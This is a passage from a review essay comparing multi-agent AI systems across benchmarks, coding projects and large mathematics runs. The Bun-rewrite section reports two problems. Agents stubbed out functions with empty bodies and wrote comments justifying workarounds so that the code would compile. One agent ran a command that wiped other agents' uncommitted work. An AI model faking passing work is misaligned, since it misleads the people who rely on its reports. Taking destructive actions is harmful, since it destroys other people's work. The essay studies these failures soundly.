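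| AFlow | 84% ($275) | 33% ($785) | 39% ($998) | 76% ($190) |
| Agentic supernet | 87% ($39) | 35% ($221) | 33% ($95) | 82% ($126) |
| MAS-Orchestra | 86% ($42) | 38% ($147) | 42% ($84) | 78% ($87) |

The cost of generated teams varies widely, although the paper's best-known figure is that they cost up to ten times as much as the vote for negligible gains. Hu and colleagues' search cost 18 times as much on the science questions, while the supernet and MAS-Orchestra cost slightly less than the vote. A company would also pay for a search only once and could spread the cost over thousands of later questions. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence against these systems, because outside the hard maths problems none of them clearly beat the vote, and several did much worse.

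Jwalapuram and colleagues then examined the designs and found that half of AFlow's 14 final workflows ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is almost the same as the rival method. If voting is the best option available, a good search should find it, but that does not justify the cost of the search. MAS-Orchestra chose debate or self-criticism for nearly every question, and used debate more on the science questions than on the harder maths ones, so it had not learned to match the team to the difficulty.

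Each search had only 32 validation questions to learn from. If a design's true accuracy is 85%, its score on 32 questions will typically be off by about 6 points by chance, which is more than most differences between designs. A search that keeps the highest-scoring design will therefore often keep one that scored well by luck. To save money, the researchers also cut the search with GPT-5 from its usual 30 rounds to as few as five on some benchmarks, and they trained the supernet for only one round.

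To test whether the benchmarks were to blame, they invented a task that suits a team. An agent receives a month of share prices and the trades of two to six investors, and must work out which investor could have reached a certain profit first. Each investor can be analysed separately until the final comparison. With GPT-5, the vote scored 57.0%, MAS-Orchestra about 63% and a team designed by the researchers 96.5%. The designed team cost only slightly more than the vote. In it, one agent identifies the investors and targets, others find the relevant trades, and others do the calculations. Ordinary code starts these agents in parallel and compares the results.

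This is a large win for hand-written organisation, but the researchers also wrote the task and knew exactly which steps it required. Some of the gain may come from the code rather than from dividing the work among agents, and testing a single agent with the same code would help separate the two. The design's score also depended on the model. With GPT-4o it scored 22.6%, about the same as the vote, because GPT-4o made too many errors in finding and calculating the numbers.

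### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict comes from the baselines. Each success shrinks when its rival gets a better way to use computation or context:

| Result | Gain over a plain single agent | Gain over a stronger single-agent method |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2.5*, BrowseComp | 17.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Pappu and colleagues, maths and physics | 17.9 points | 8.0 points |
| Pappu and colleagues, knowledge and logic | 6.9 points | 0.7 points |

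The studies mostly agree where they overlap. Pappu and colleagues and Jwalapuram and colleagues both used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In Pappu and colleagues' study, the team scored 80% and the single model with equal computation scored 79%. In Jwalapuram and colleagues' study, the vote over five GPT-5 answers did as well as any generated team. Pappu and colleagues found their largest gains in mathematics, and hard maths was the one standard benchmark where Jwalapuram and colleagues found clear gains with strong models. This fits the idea that a team helps most when its members can check one another's reasoning, though weaker models gained little on hard maths.

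The task cannot fully explain the difference in results, since generated teams also did poorly on web research, where Kimi's swarm did well. A more likely explanation is the mix of models. Jwalapuram and colleagues ran every agent in a team on the same model. When Pappu and colleagues used three copies of one model, their team lost nearly all of its advantage over voting in maths and physics. Kimi's subagents also share a model, but the orchestrator gives them different material to read, so their work need not overlap.

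The kind of learning probably also matters, but reinforcement learning alone does not distinguish the successes from the failures, because both Kimi's orchestrator and MAS-Orchestra used it. Kimi's orchestrator can write any subtask, while MAS-Orchestra had to choose among four ready-made kinds of agent. Pappu and colleagues' method also learns from whole transcripts, which can reveal why a discussion failed. A search that uses only scores lacks this information. No study has compared these methods on the same tasks with equal computation, so these explanations are tentative.

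If the Bitter Lesson holds, learned organisation should overtake hand-written organisation as computation increases. Moonshot found that accuracy in its training environment and the amount of parallel work both rose steadily as training continued, but it did not plot a hand-written team on the same scale. When Jwalapuram and colleagues ran Hu and colleagues' search on the science questions, accuracy often peaked early and then fell. There were so few validation questions that more rounds may mainly have created more chances for a design to score well by luck. The share-price task would suit a larger search, because a program can generate as many new problems as needed and check every answer. If that search found a team as good as the hand-designed one, it would be much stronger evidence for the Bitter Lesson than a gain of a few points on BrowseComp.

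## Reports from software and research projects run by agent teams

A model usually answers a benchmark question in minutes. Since 2025, companies that build agents have also had teams of them work on whole programs for days or weeks, and some of the companies' engineers have published detailed accounts of the work.

These project reports are good evidence that a team of agents can do a job, and of what broke along the way, but much weaker evidence of what a different arrangement would have achieved. When a team fails, its engineer changes the prompts, tests or roles until work resumes, and seldom keeps a second team running under the old rules for comparison. The engineers also work for companies that sell models or agent tools, and have little reason to write up projects they abandoned.

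### A research team with a larger budget

In June 2025 Anthropic explained how Claude's Research feature answers questions that need a lot of searching. A lead agent plans the research and starts subagents, which search in parallel, and a final agent adds citations. People fixed these roles, but the lead agent chooses the subtasks and the number of subagents.

According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the search and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. The 90.2% is a relative gain, so if the test counts correct answers, the single agent got at most 53% right, since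 a higher score would put the team above 100%.

The team probably also used far more computation. Anthropic found that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic says this is the main reason that teams work. On BrowseComp, token use explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and model choice raised this to 95%. These figures come from a different test, so they do not mean that tokens caused 80% of the team's gain. But they suggest that a single agent with four times the tokens would have closed part of the gap, as larger budgets often do in controlled experiments. Upgrading from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's tokens did.

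Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the developers on their early failures. Lead agents started 50 subagents for simple questions, agents searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and they distracted each other with updates. The developers corrected this mainly through prompts. The lead must now give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. It usually starts three to five subagents at once, and each can use several tools at the same time. These two changes cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

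At that time Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for agent teams, because fewer parts of it can run in parallel and agents were not yet good at coordinating as they worked. Within eight months, Cursor and Anthropic had both used them to write large programs.

### Equal agents at Cursor

Cursor's engineers expected a fixed plan to be too rigid for a large project, so in their first attempt all agents had equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, then used a lock like the one in Claude Code to claim a task. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and that twenty agents did only as much work as two or three.

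The engineers then dropped the lock and instead rejected any update based on out-of-date information. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem or a complete feature, much as none took responsibility for the whole program in the sepsis experiment. Anthropic similarly found in its August 2026 experiments that agents worked together efficiently when they could treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but had trouble working as long-lived peers with no hierarchy.

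The arrangement that worked for Cursor had fixed roles. Planners explored the code, created tasks and could start other planners for particular areas. Each worker finished one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. The engineers also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented. Lin concludes that the right amount of structure lies "somewhere in the middle", and that prompts mattered more than the harness or the model.

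With this arrangement, hundreds of agents wrote a web browser with over a million lines of code in close to a week. Cursor later conceded that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In February 2026, a team without an orchestrator did much better. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that translates the C language into instructions a processor can run. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the standard software for combining programmers' changes, forced the second to choose another. The agents had no other way to communicate. They merged each other's changes and mostly worked on whatever seemed the most obvious next problem.

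The agents divided most of the work among themselves, but Carlini assigned some jobs. One agent removed duplicate code, for instance, and others worked on speed, design and documentation.

The two projects differed in their models, size and locks, so several things could explain why equal agents succeeded here and failed at Cursor. The most important is probably that a compiler has large existing test suites. Each failing test is a small job with a clear end, which any agent can pick up without a manager. Lin doesn't describe any ready-made jobs like these for Cursor's equal agents, who had to work out for themselves what the project needed.

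The compiler team ran into trouble when the tests no longer divided the work among the agents. Compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is a single large job, and in effect the agents had to fix each fault before they could reach the next. Every agent hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler known to work. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault lay outside the files compiled with the agents' compiler. If it broke, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. With one faulty file among 128, halving the number of possible files each time would find it in seven builds. Agents could now fix different faults in different files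 at the same time. Some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those required a further search for pairs.

Carlini fixed this by changing the verifier, which shortened the critical path without adding a manager or new roles. Carlini put most of the effort into such tests and the feedback from them. The test program printed only a few lines, to save the agents' context. It also had a fast mode that ran 1% or 10% of the tests, because agents left alone would spend hours testing. Each agent got a different sample, which stayed the same across runs so that the agent could spot anything it had broken.

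The finished compiler can build Linux for three processor families and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. However, it relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiles run more slowly than those compiled by GCC with all optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults, but new features kept breaking old ones. The model's ability seemed to be the limit. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, and Opus 4.5 was the first of them to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real program.

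### Who decided what in the Bun rewrite

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 as they translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its more than 535,000 lines of Zig kept producing memory errors of a kind that Rust's compiler catches. Anthropic owns Bun, so this too is a company's account of its own product.

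| | Sumner | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Translate everything at once and keep the old design | – |
| Translation rules | Discussed them for three hours and read the result | Wrote the guide and worked out when to free each piece of memory |
| Division of labour | One writer, two reviewers and one fixer for each piece | Wrote the workflows that ran this loop |
| Code | Read parts of it beside the original | Translated, reviewed and repaired all of it |
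| Release | Decided when to merge | – |

Sumner tried the loop on three files before translating all 1,448. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. This was a designed team, although agents helped write down the design.

The full run failed within about two minutes. One agent used a git command that set unfinished changes aside, another restored them, and then an agent ran a command that deletes uncommitted work. Giving each agent its own copy of the code would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned those commands and had the agents share four copies, with 16 agents on each.

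Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents put empty functions in place of those that would not compile and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours. In both cases Sumner changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand, so one correction applied to all 64 agents.

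### Whether newer models need less structure

Cursor's second large project comes closest to a controlled comparison. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares Cursor's old swarm with a redesigned one at rebuilding the database SQLite from its 835-page manual. Both swarms used the same models and had the same amount of time. After four hours, the new swarm passed between 73% and 85% of a test suite, depending on the models, and the old one passed between 11% and 77%. The new swarm did better with every combination of models.

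The redesign added a lot of structure. Planners had to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the work decided the same question. A neutral agent settled conflicting changes. If a worker reported that a file had grown too large, the system blocked changes to it until another agent had split it up. With Grok 4.5, the old swarm accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts within two hours, and Cursor paused it. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

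With the same models, a better hand-made organisation helped a great deal. Cursor changed many rules and the software that stores the code at the same time, so nobody can tell which change mattered most. Some of the new structure also gave agents more freedom. They could break code outside their own task if they left a comment explaining why, and they decided what went into a shared guide that they maintained.

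Hand-written structure can also fail to suit a newer model. Cursor wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparison, but it took the prompts more literally than the other models did and fell into runaway spirals. The engineers had no time to tune the prompts, so they used the older GPT-5.5.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written by dozens of agents. The first attempts had failed because agents lost track of the project. A purpose-built platform, Prove2Me, solved this by linking every statement to the smaller ones it depended on and showing which were ready to work on. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) described an attempt to remove this structure. Agents repeated the job without the platform, using an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work.

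| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Direction | A researcher and Prove2Me | One lead agent with 999 helpers |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |

The new team therefore managed without a specialised tool that the earlier agents had needed. It also had a large head start, because Anthropic gave it 47 proved lemmas (intermediate results) from the first proof and a list containing the theorem and 59 milestones towards proving it. That list already divided much of the work, although Martin describes the lead and helpers as the only structure the team received. The September model was roughly comparable to Fable 5.1, only one version behind, so the head start may explain more of the saving than the newer model.

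When 100 agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Anthropic therefore gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine.

### What the projects cost

| Project | Agents at once | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | Hundreds | About a week | Not published |
| C compiler | 16 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 |
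| Bun | 64 at peak | 11 days | About $165,000 |
| SQLite | Not published | Over four hours to pass every test | $1,339 to $10,565 |

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year for the rewrite, but adds that nobody would have started such a project. About 92% of the tokens used in the rewrite were text that the agents had already processed and reread from a cache at a lower price.

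For SQLite, the choice of worker model explained most of the difference in cost. When GPT-5.5 did all the work, the workers alone cost $9,373. When Opus 4.8 planned and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the tasks, the workers cost $411, and the planner accounted for about two-thirds of the bill. Lin argues that only a few decisions in a large job need the best model. This is an economic reason to separate planners from workers, and it would hold even if one model could do both jobs equally well.

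### What automatic tests catch and miss

Automatic checks made most of these projects possible. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version, and on Linux they made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Compiler errors also served as a list of jobs, with about 16,000 errors divided among 64 agents. In the Fermat project, the proof language Lean checked every step.

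A good test suite still misses some faults. Bun's rewrite passed all its tests on six platforms before Sumner merged it, but it still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, the old code updated some data inside a check that ran in every version of the program. Rust omits the equivalent check from release versions, so the update was lost there, although the developers' version worked. In another, the translation kept a temporary value of 64 where the original could use 2,048. This lowered a limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached the lower limit.

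The existence of the test suite was hidden from the SQLite swarms, so they could not write code just to pass it. But the score did not measure how tidy or compact the program was. With Fable 5 as planner, the old and new swarms both eventually passed every test, the old one with 64,305 lines of code and the new one with 9,908. That difference would matter to a company that had to maintain the program.

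Anthropic's research system had no equivalent of a compiler or a test suite. Its developers used a language model to grade the answers. This worked well, but human testers noticed that the agents kept choosing websites written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs. The developers had to add advice on judging sources to the prompts.

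## Large groups of agents that solved open problems in mathematics

In September 2026 OpenAI used a far larger group of agents than any of these project teams to work on a problem that had been open for about 90 years. The run persuaded Mollick that AI can organise its own work. A computer has verified every step of the proof, but it is harder to tell how much the organisation of the work contributed to it, or how much of that organisation came from the agents.

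### The problem and its four versions

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density with velocity $u$, pressure $p$, viscosity $\nu$ and an outside force $f$, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Viscosity smooths out differences in speed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can still develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that the flow always stays smooth if no outside force acts, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats at regular intervals (B). Statements C and D are that the flow can break down in those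 two spaces, respectively, if a smooth outside force is allowed. Because only C and D allow a force, A and C could both be true.

OpenAI's agents proved C and D. Allowing a force makes part of the proof easy, because one can choose almost any flow and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it. But the force has to stay smooth while the flow's speed grows without limit, so the growing terms must cancel very precisely. The agents found a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin shape. It shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps its total energy finite.

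### The run from start to finish

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and on 1 September they started agents on all the open ones and a few other important problems. The agents ran on an unreleased model that was still in training but already much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of various sizes and could communicate only within their own group. The researchers gave versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups and versions C and D to others.

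They also set some problems they considered easier. One concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity ($\nu = 0$). Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that a smooth flow can develop a singularity even with no outside force.

This surprised the researchers and made Navier–Stokes look like the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to this one and gave them the Euler result. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to combine the most useful insights from each group into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

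That group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached its proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it. If the Euler group started at the same time as the others, the Navier–Stokes agents had the Euler result for at most about 38 hours before they finished.

### Who made which decision

| Decision | Made by |
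|---|---|
| Which problems to attempt, and when | People |
| Which version of the problem each group received | People |
| Moving agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result | People |
| Switching to the newer model | People |
| Keeping the groups on different approaches | People asked for variety; agents chose the approaches |
| Sharing ideas between groups | People started it; Codex selected and summarised the ideas |
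| What to tell other members of the same group | Agents |
| The mathematics | Agents |
| Writing the proof in Lean | GPT-6 Astra |

Mollick called the coordination structure "remarkably thin", and it takes only a few lines to describe. Shepherd (2026), looking at the same facts in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, saw "a substantial research process" behind the announcement. Both descriptions are fair, because the researchers set few rules but stayed involved and changed the plan as results came in.

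Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, compared the staff's role to that of a bumble bee carrying information from group to group. Metz also reports, in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, that researchers passed key ideas between the teams. According to OpenAI, Codex consolidated those ideas. Both accounts can be true if Codex wrote the summaries and people decided when to request them and where to send them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, which is more accurate than describing 10,000 agents working without human direction.

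People did much of an orchestrator's work between the groups. They moved workers to the most promising job, passed on what others had learned, and let agents explore separately before sharing ideas, which had also helped in the controlled experiments. A current model could probably have made some of these decisions. For example, Navier–Stokes was a natural next step after the Euler result, but nobody tested whether agents would have stopped work on five other famous problems to pursue it.

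The way the 10,000 agents in the large group divided up the work would be better evidence for self-organisation, but OpenAI's account does not explain it. The agents may have had leaders, a shared list of tasks, fixed roles set by the prompts, or none of these. OpenAI offered to show its prompts to two mathematicians working on related problems, but did not include the prompts in its announcement. If they assigned roles, the group had more structure than Mollick thought. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had trained the model to work in a team, so the run can't show whether learned organisation works better than hand-written organisation.

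### What the message counts suggest

OpenAI reports that the agents used about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes. Divided among 10,000 agents over 88 hours, this comes to:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Output tokens per agent | 13 million |
| Output tokens per agent per second | 41 |
| Messages per agent | 270 |
| Time between one agent's messages | about 20 minutes |
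| Output tokens per message | about 48,000 |

An agent therefore wrote at most a short novel's worth of tokens between messages, most of it presumably reasoning and calculation. The agents' messages to each other made up only about 1% of their output if a typical message had 500 tokens, or about 4% if it had 2,000.

The agents probably spent more than that on coordination. An agent works out whom to ask, or how to split a lemma between two others, in its ordinary reasoning, and those tokens don't count as messages. The published total also leaves out reading. If each message went to only one agent, each agent would have read 270 messages on average, or 135,000 tokens at 500 tokens a message. If every message went to the whole group, each agent would have read 1.35 billion tokens, far more than a model can hold in its context window. So the agents almost certainly read only a small selection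 of the messages.

If each message went to one recipient, at least 94% of the group's roughly 50 million pairs of agents never messaged each other directly. The figures are not enough to determine whether the agents relied on selective messages, a shared workspace or both.

Agents on Navier–Stokes sent about 60% more messages per output token than agents on the other problems. In total, agents sent 4.9 million messages and used about 300 billion output tokens. Subtracting the Navier–Stokes figures leaves 2.2 million messages and 170 billion tokens for the other problems, or one message per 77,000 tokens. Perhaps larger groups need more messages, or perhaps agents have more to tell each other when they are making progress.

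These figures are all averages, and individual agents could have differed widely. If 100 lead agents had sent half the messages, they would have sent 13,500 each and the others about 136 each. The group would then have been a hierarchy, but the average would still be 270 messages per agent. The number of agents is also uncertain. About 10,000 ran at the same time in the successful group, but more may have taken part if new agents replaced old ones. The 130 billion tokens may also include work by other groups on the same problem, such as those trying to prove versions A and B. If most agents joined only after the Euler result, they worked for fewer hours and wrote faster than the table implies.

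Even so, OpenAI's executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, or $650 per agent, not counting the text the agents read. The unreleased model may cost OpenAI more or less to run.

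### The comparisons that are missing

No one has repeated this run with a different arrangement of agents. The most useful comparison would give 10,000 isolated agents the same model, the same Euler result to start from and 13 million tokens each. Lean could identify a correct proof, so the comparison would need no vote or judge. If one of the isolated agents succeeded, that would be evidence that the original result came from repeated attempts with a strong model, and the 2.7 million messages might have been unnecessary. If all of them failed, the case for communication would be much stronger.

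A single agent would be a less practical alternative, because it would need 100 years to write the same 130 billion tokens at 41 tokens a second. This is a strong argument for parallel work if the problem required that much output, but nobody knows whether it did. A large part of the total may have gone to approaches that failed or that several agents tried at once.

The Euler run suggests that a major result doesn't have to take thousands of agents. If its 100 agents wrote at the same average pace as the Navier–Stokes agents, they used about 740 million tokens, roughly 0.6% of the Navier–Stokes total. The problems are different, so 100 agents might not have been enough for Navier–Stokes, which is harder. An obvious test would be to try one group of 100 on it, or a hundred such groups working separately.

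It would also help to run the same group of 10,000 agents on a weaker model, such as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's stated reasons for starting were the rumours and a "step change in performance" in its new model, not a new way of organising agents. The model changed again partway through, and OpenAI has not reported how much progress came before the switch. In May, an OpenAI model had already disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture without a team. If a weaker model succeeded in the same structure, that would be good evidence for the structure, while a failure would suggest that the model made the difference, as one would expect from the Bitter Lesson.

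The other Millennium problems provide a rough comparison. The same model worked on them in similar groups, and OpenAI announced no solutions, so the model and this way of organising agents were evidently not enough to solve every problem. But the researchers moved agents off those problems before the end, so this was not a full trial.

These experiments would be expensive, since each repeat would cost about as much as the original at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. They would also need models and a stored copy of the internet from before September, because a newer model may have been trained on the published proof. Only OpenAI has the original model, so outsiders can't run the most informative comparisons.

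### Two mathematicians with the same kind of tools

Willison reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had worked in the same area for almost a year with Claude and Codex, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They proved that a flow can break down under the Euler equations when an outside force acts. The two experts led the mathematics and used AI tools along the way, whereas OpenAI's staff chose among problems and passed on results that agents had found.

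Buckmaster has questioned whether the pair's private Codex sessions helped OpenAI's model. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products improved its models.

The expert-led approach was slower, but on 20 November the two announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. By then they could study OpenAI's proof and use newer models, so this is not a fair comparison between two people and a swarm. It does show that experts could usefully add more than the direction people gave in September.

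### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Let $\Lambda(n)$ be $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of a prime $p$, and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the sum of these values stays very close to $X$:

$$\left|\sum_{n\le X}\Lambda(n) - X\right| \le C\sqrt{X}\,(\log X)^2$$

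for some constant $C$ and all $X \ge 2$.

In August, Anthropic had tried a more hands-off approach. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a new result about the share of the relevant zeros that lie where Riemann predicted, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product of the request. All 650 ideas from Claude's first session failed, and in the second it coordinated about 60 subagents. The two sessions together used 31 million output tokens, about as many as two or three of OpenAI's 10,000 agents used on average. A small team with one lead agent could therefore produce new mathematics from a short request.

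The November proof relied more on a human expert. It builds on a method Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler problem related to the hypothesis. Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at all of them. If the polynomial has degree $d$ and a zero of multiplicity $m$ at each of $N$ points, then $N \le d/m$, so a higher $m$ gives a tighter limit on $N$. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of $m$.

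*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simplified problem and guided the work to the right setting for them. Claude then proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which carry functions from one group of symmetries to another. It suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$ for a sum of length $X$. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) adds that Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

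This division of credit is based on the account of one participant, an Anthropic employee, and other experts cannot yet follow his outline. But Quanta Magazine, in *Transformation*, also judges that the result seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent results from AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasts it with hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. A single prompt can still start many agents, so it shows how little people contributed but not how the agents worked.

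A 2026 post on the blog Grey Enlightenment, which argues that an ordinary $200-a-month AI subscription could not have produced the proof, points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power he used. In his letter, he describes Claude as one collaborator, which could mean a single agent or thousands. The proof therefore can't count as a success for either a swarm or a single agent.

The proof's length suggests that many agents helped write it down. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that several independent checkers accepted it. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, or 41 days. A single agent writing 50 tokens a second without a break would produce about 177 million tokens in that time. At 10 tokens a line, the finished code alone would take 170 million, leaving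 almost none for thinking or corrections.

Anthropic's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about 460 output tokens for each finished line. At that rate, the Riemann proof would have needed about 7.8 billion tokens, the output of some 44 agents working around the clock for all 41 days. The estimate would be too high if ordinary programs generated much of the code. Alpöge has said that most of the code is probably unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), so a tidier proof might have needed far fewer agents. The number of agents that wrote the proof in Lean would also be a poor guide to how many it took to find the idea, because writing a proof in Lean splits easily into separate lemmas.

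## Groups of agents that were given no shared task

People set the goal for the agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. Researchers have also watched groups of agents with no common goal, in laboratory games and on a social network with about two million registered agents. Some of these groups became orderly without anyone organising them, though an orderly group can still be no more capable than one of its members.

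### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) asked groups of agents to choose between two options that differed only in name, k and z. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026, and Öz (2026) described it for a wider audience in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

At the start, half of the agents support each letter. A program then picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the others and the letter each supports, and asks it to choose a letter. The agent remembers nothing from earlier turns, and the prompt doesn't tell it to agree with anyone. The program also swaps the two letters at random, so a model's preference for one of them can't decide the result. The run ends when all the agents agree or when each has had about ten turns.

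In groups of 50, agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agreed in all 20 runs, while agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. One rule described the choices of every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. Let $m$ be the lead of the first option, meaning its share of the agents minus the other option's share. An agent then chooses the first option with probability

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

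The number $\beta$, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support k, a lead of 20 percentage points ($m = 0.2$). With $\beta = 0.5$, the next agent picks k 55% of the time, so new choices favour k by 10 points and the lead shrinks. With $\beta = 2$, the agent picks k 69% of the time, so new choices favour k by 38 points and the lead grows. The dividing line between these two cases is $\beta = 1$.

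Physicists use the same equation in the Curie–Weiss model, a simple model of a magnet. Each atom points up or down and tends to line up with the average of the others, while heat knocks atoms out of line. A stronger majority force corresponds to a lower temperature, so a group running a weak model resembles a magnet that is too hot to stay magnetised.

Complete agreement needs a stronger force than a lasting majority does. Even when everyone agrees, an agent breaks away with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$, so a group of $N$ has roughly $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any moment. That number is below one only if

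$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but for most models the force weakened as the list of agents grew longer. Agreement became practically out of reach at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. In general, models with better scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning could agree in larger groups. The evidence at the top of the range is thin, since the preprint's timings include only one run with 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents.

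The limit seems to have disappeared in newer models. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement and found no limit for Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. GPT-4o's majority force still declined with group size, but not when the prompt included the number of supporters on each side. Itkin concludes that the older models were misreading long lists. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o did well at every group size when asked only which opinion was more common. It could apparently read the list, but used it less reliably when choosing its own opinion.

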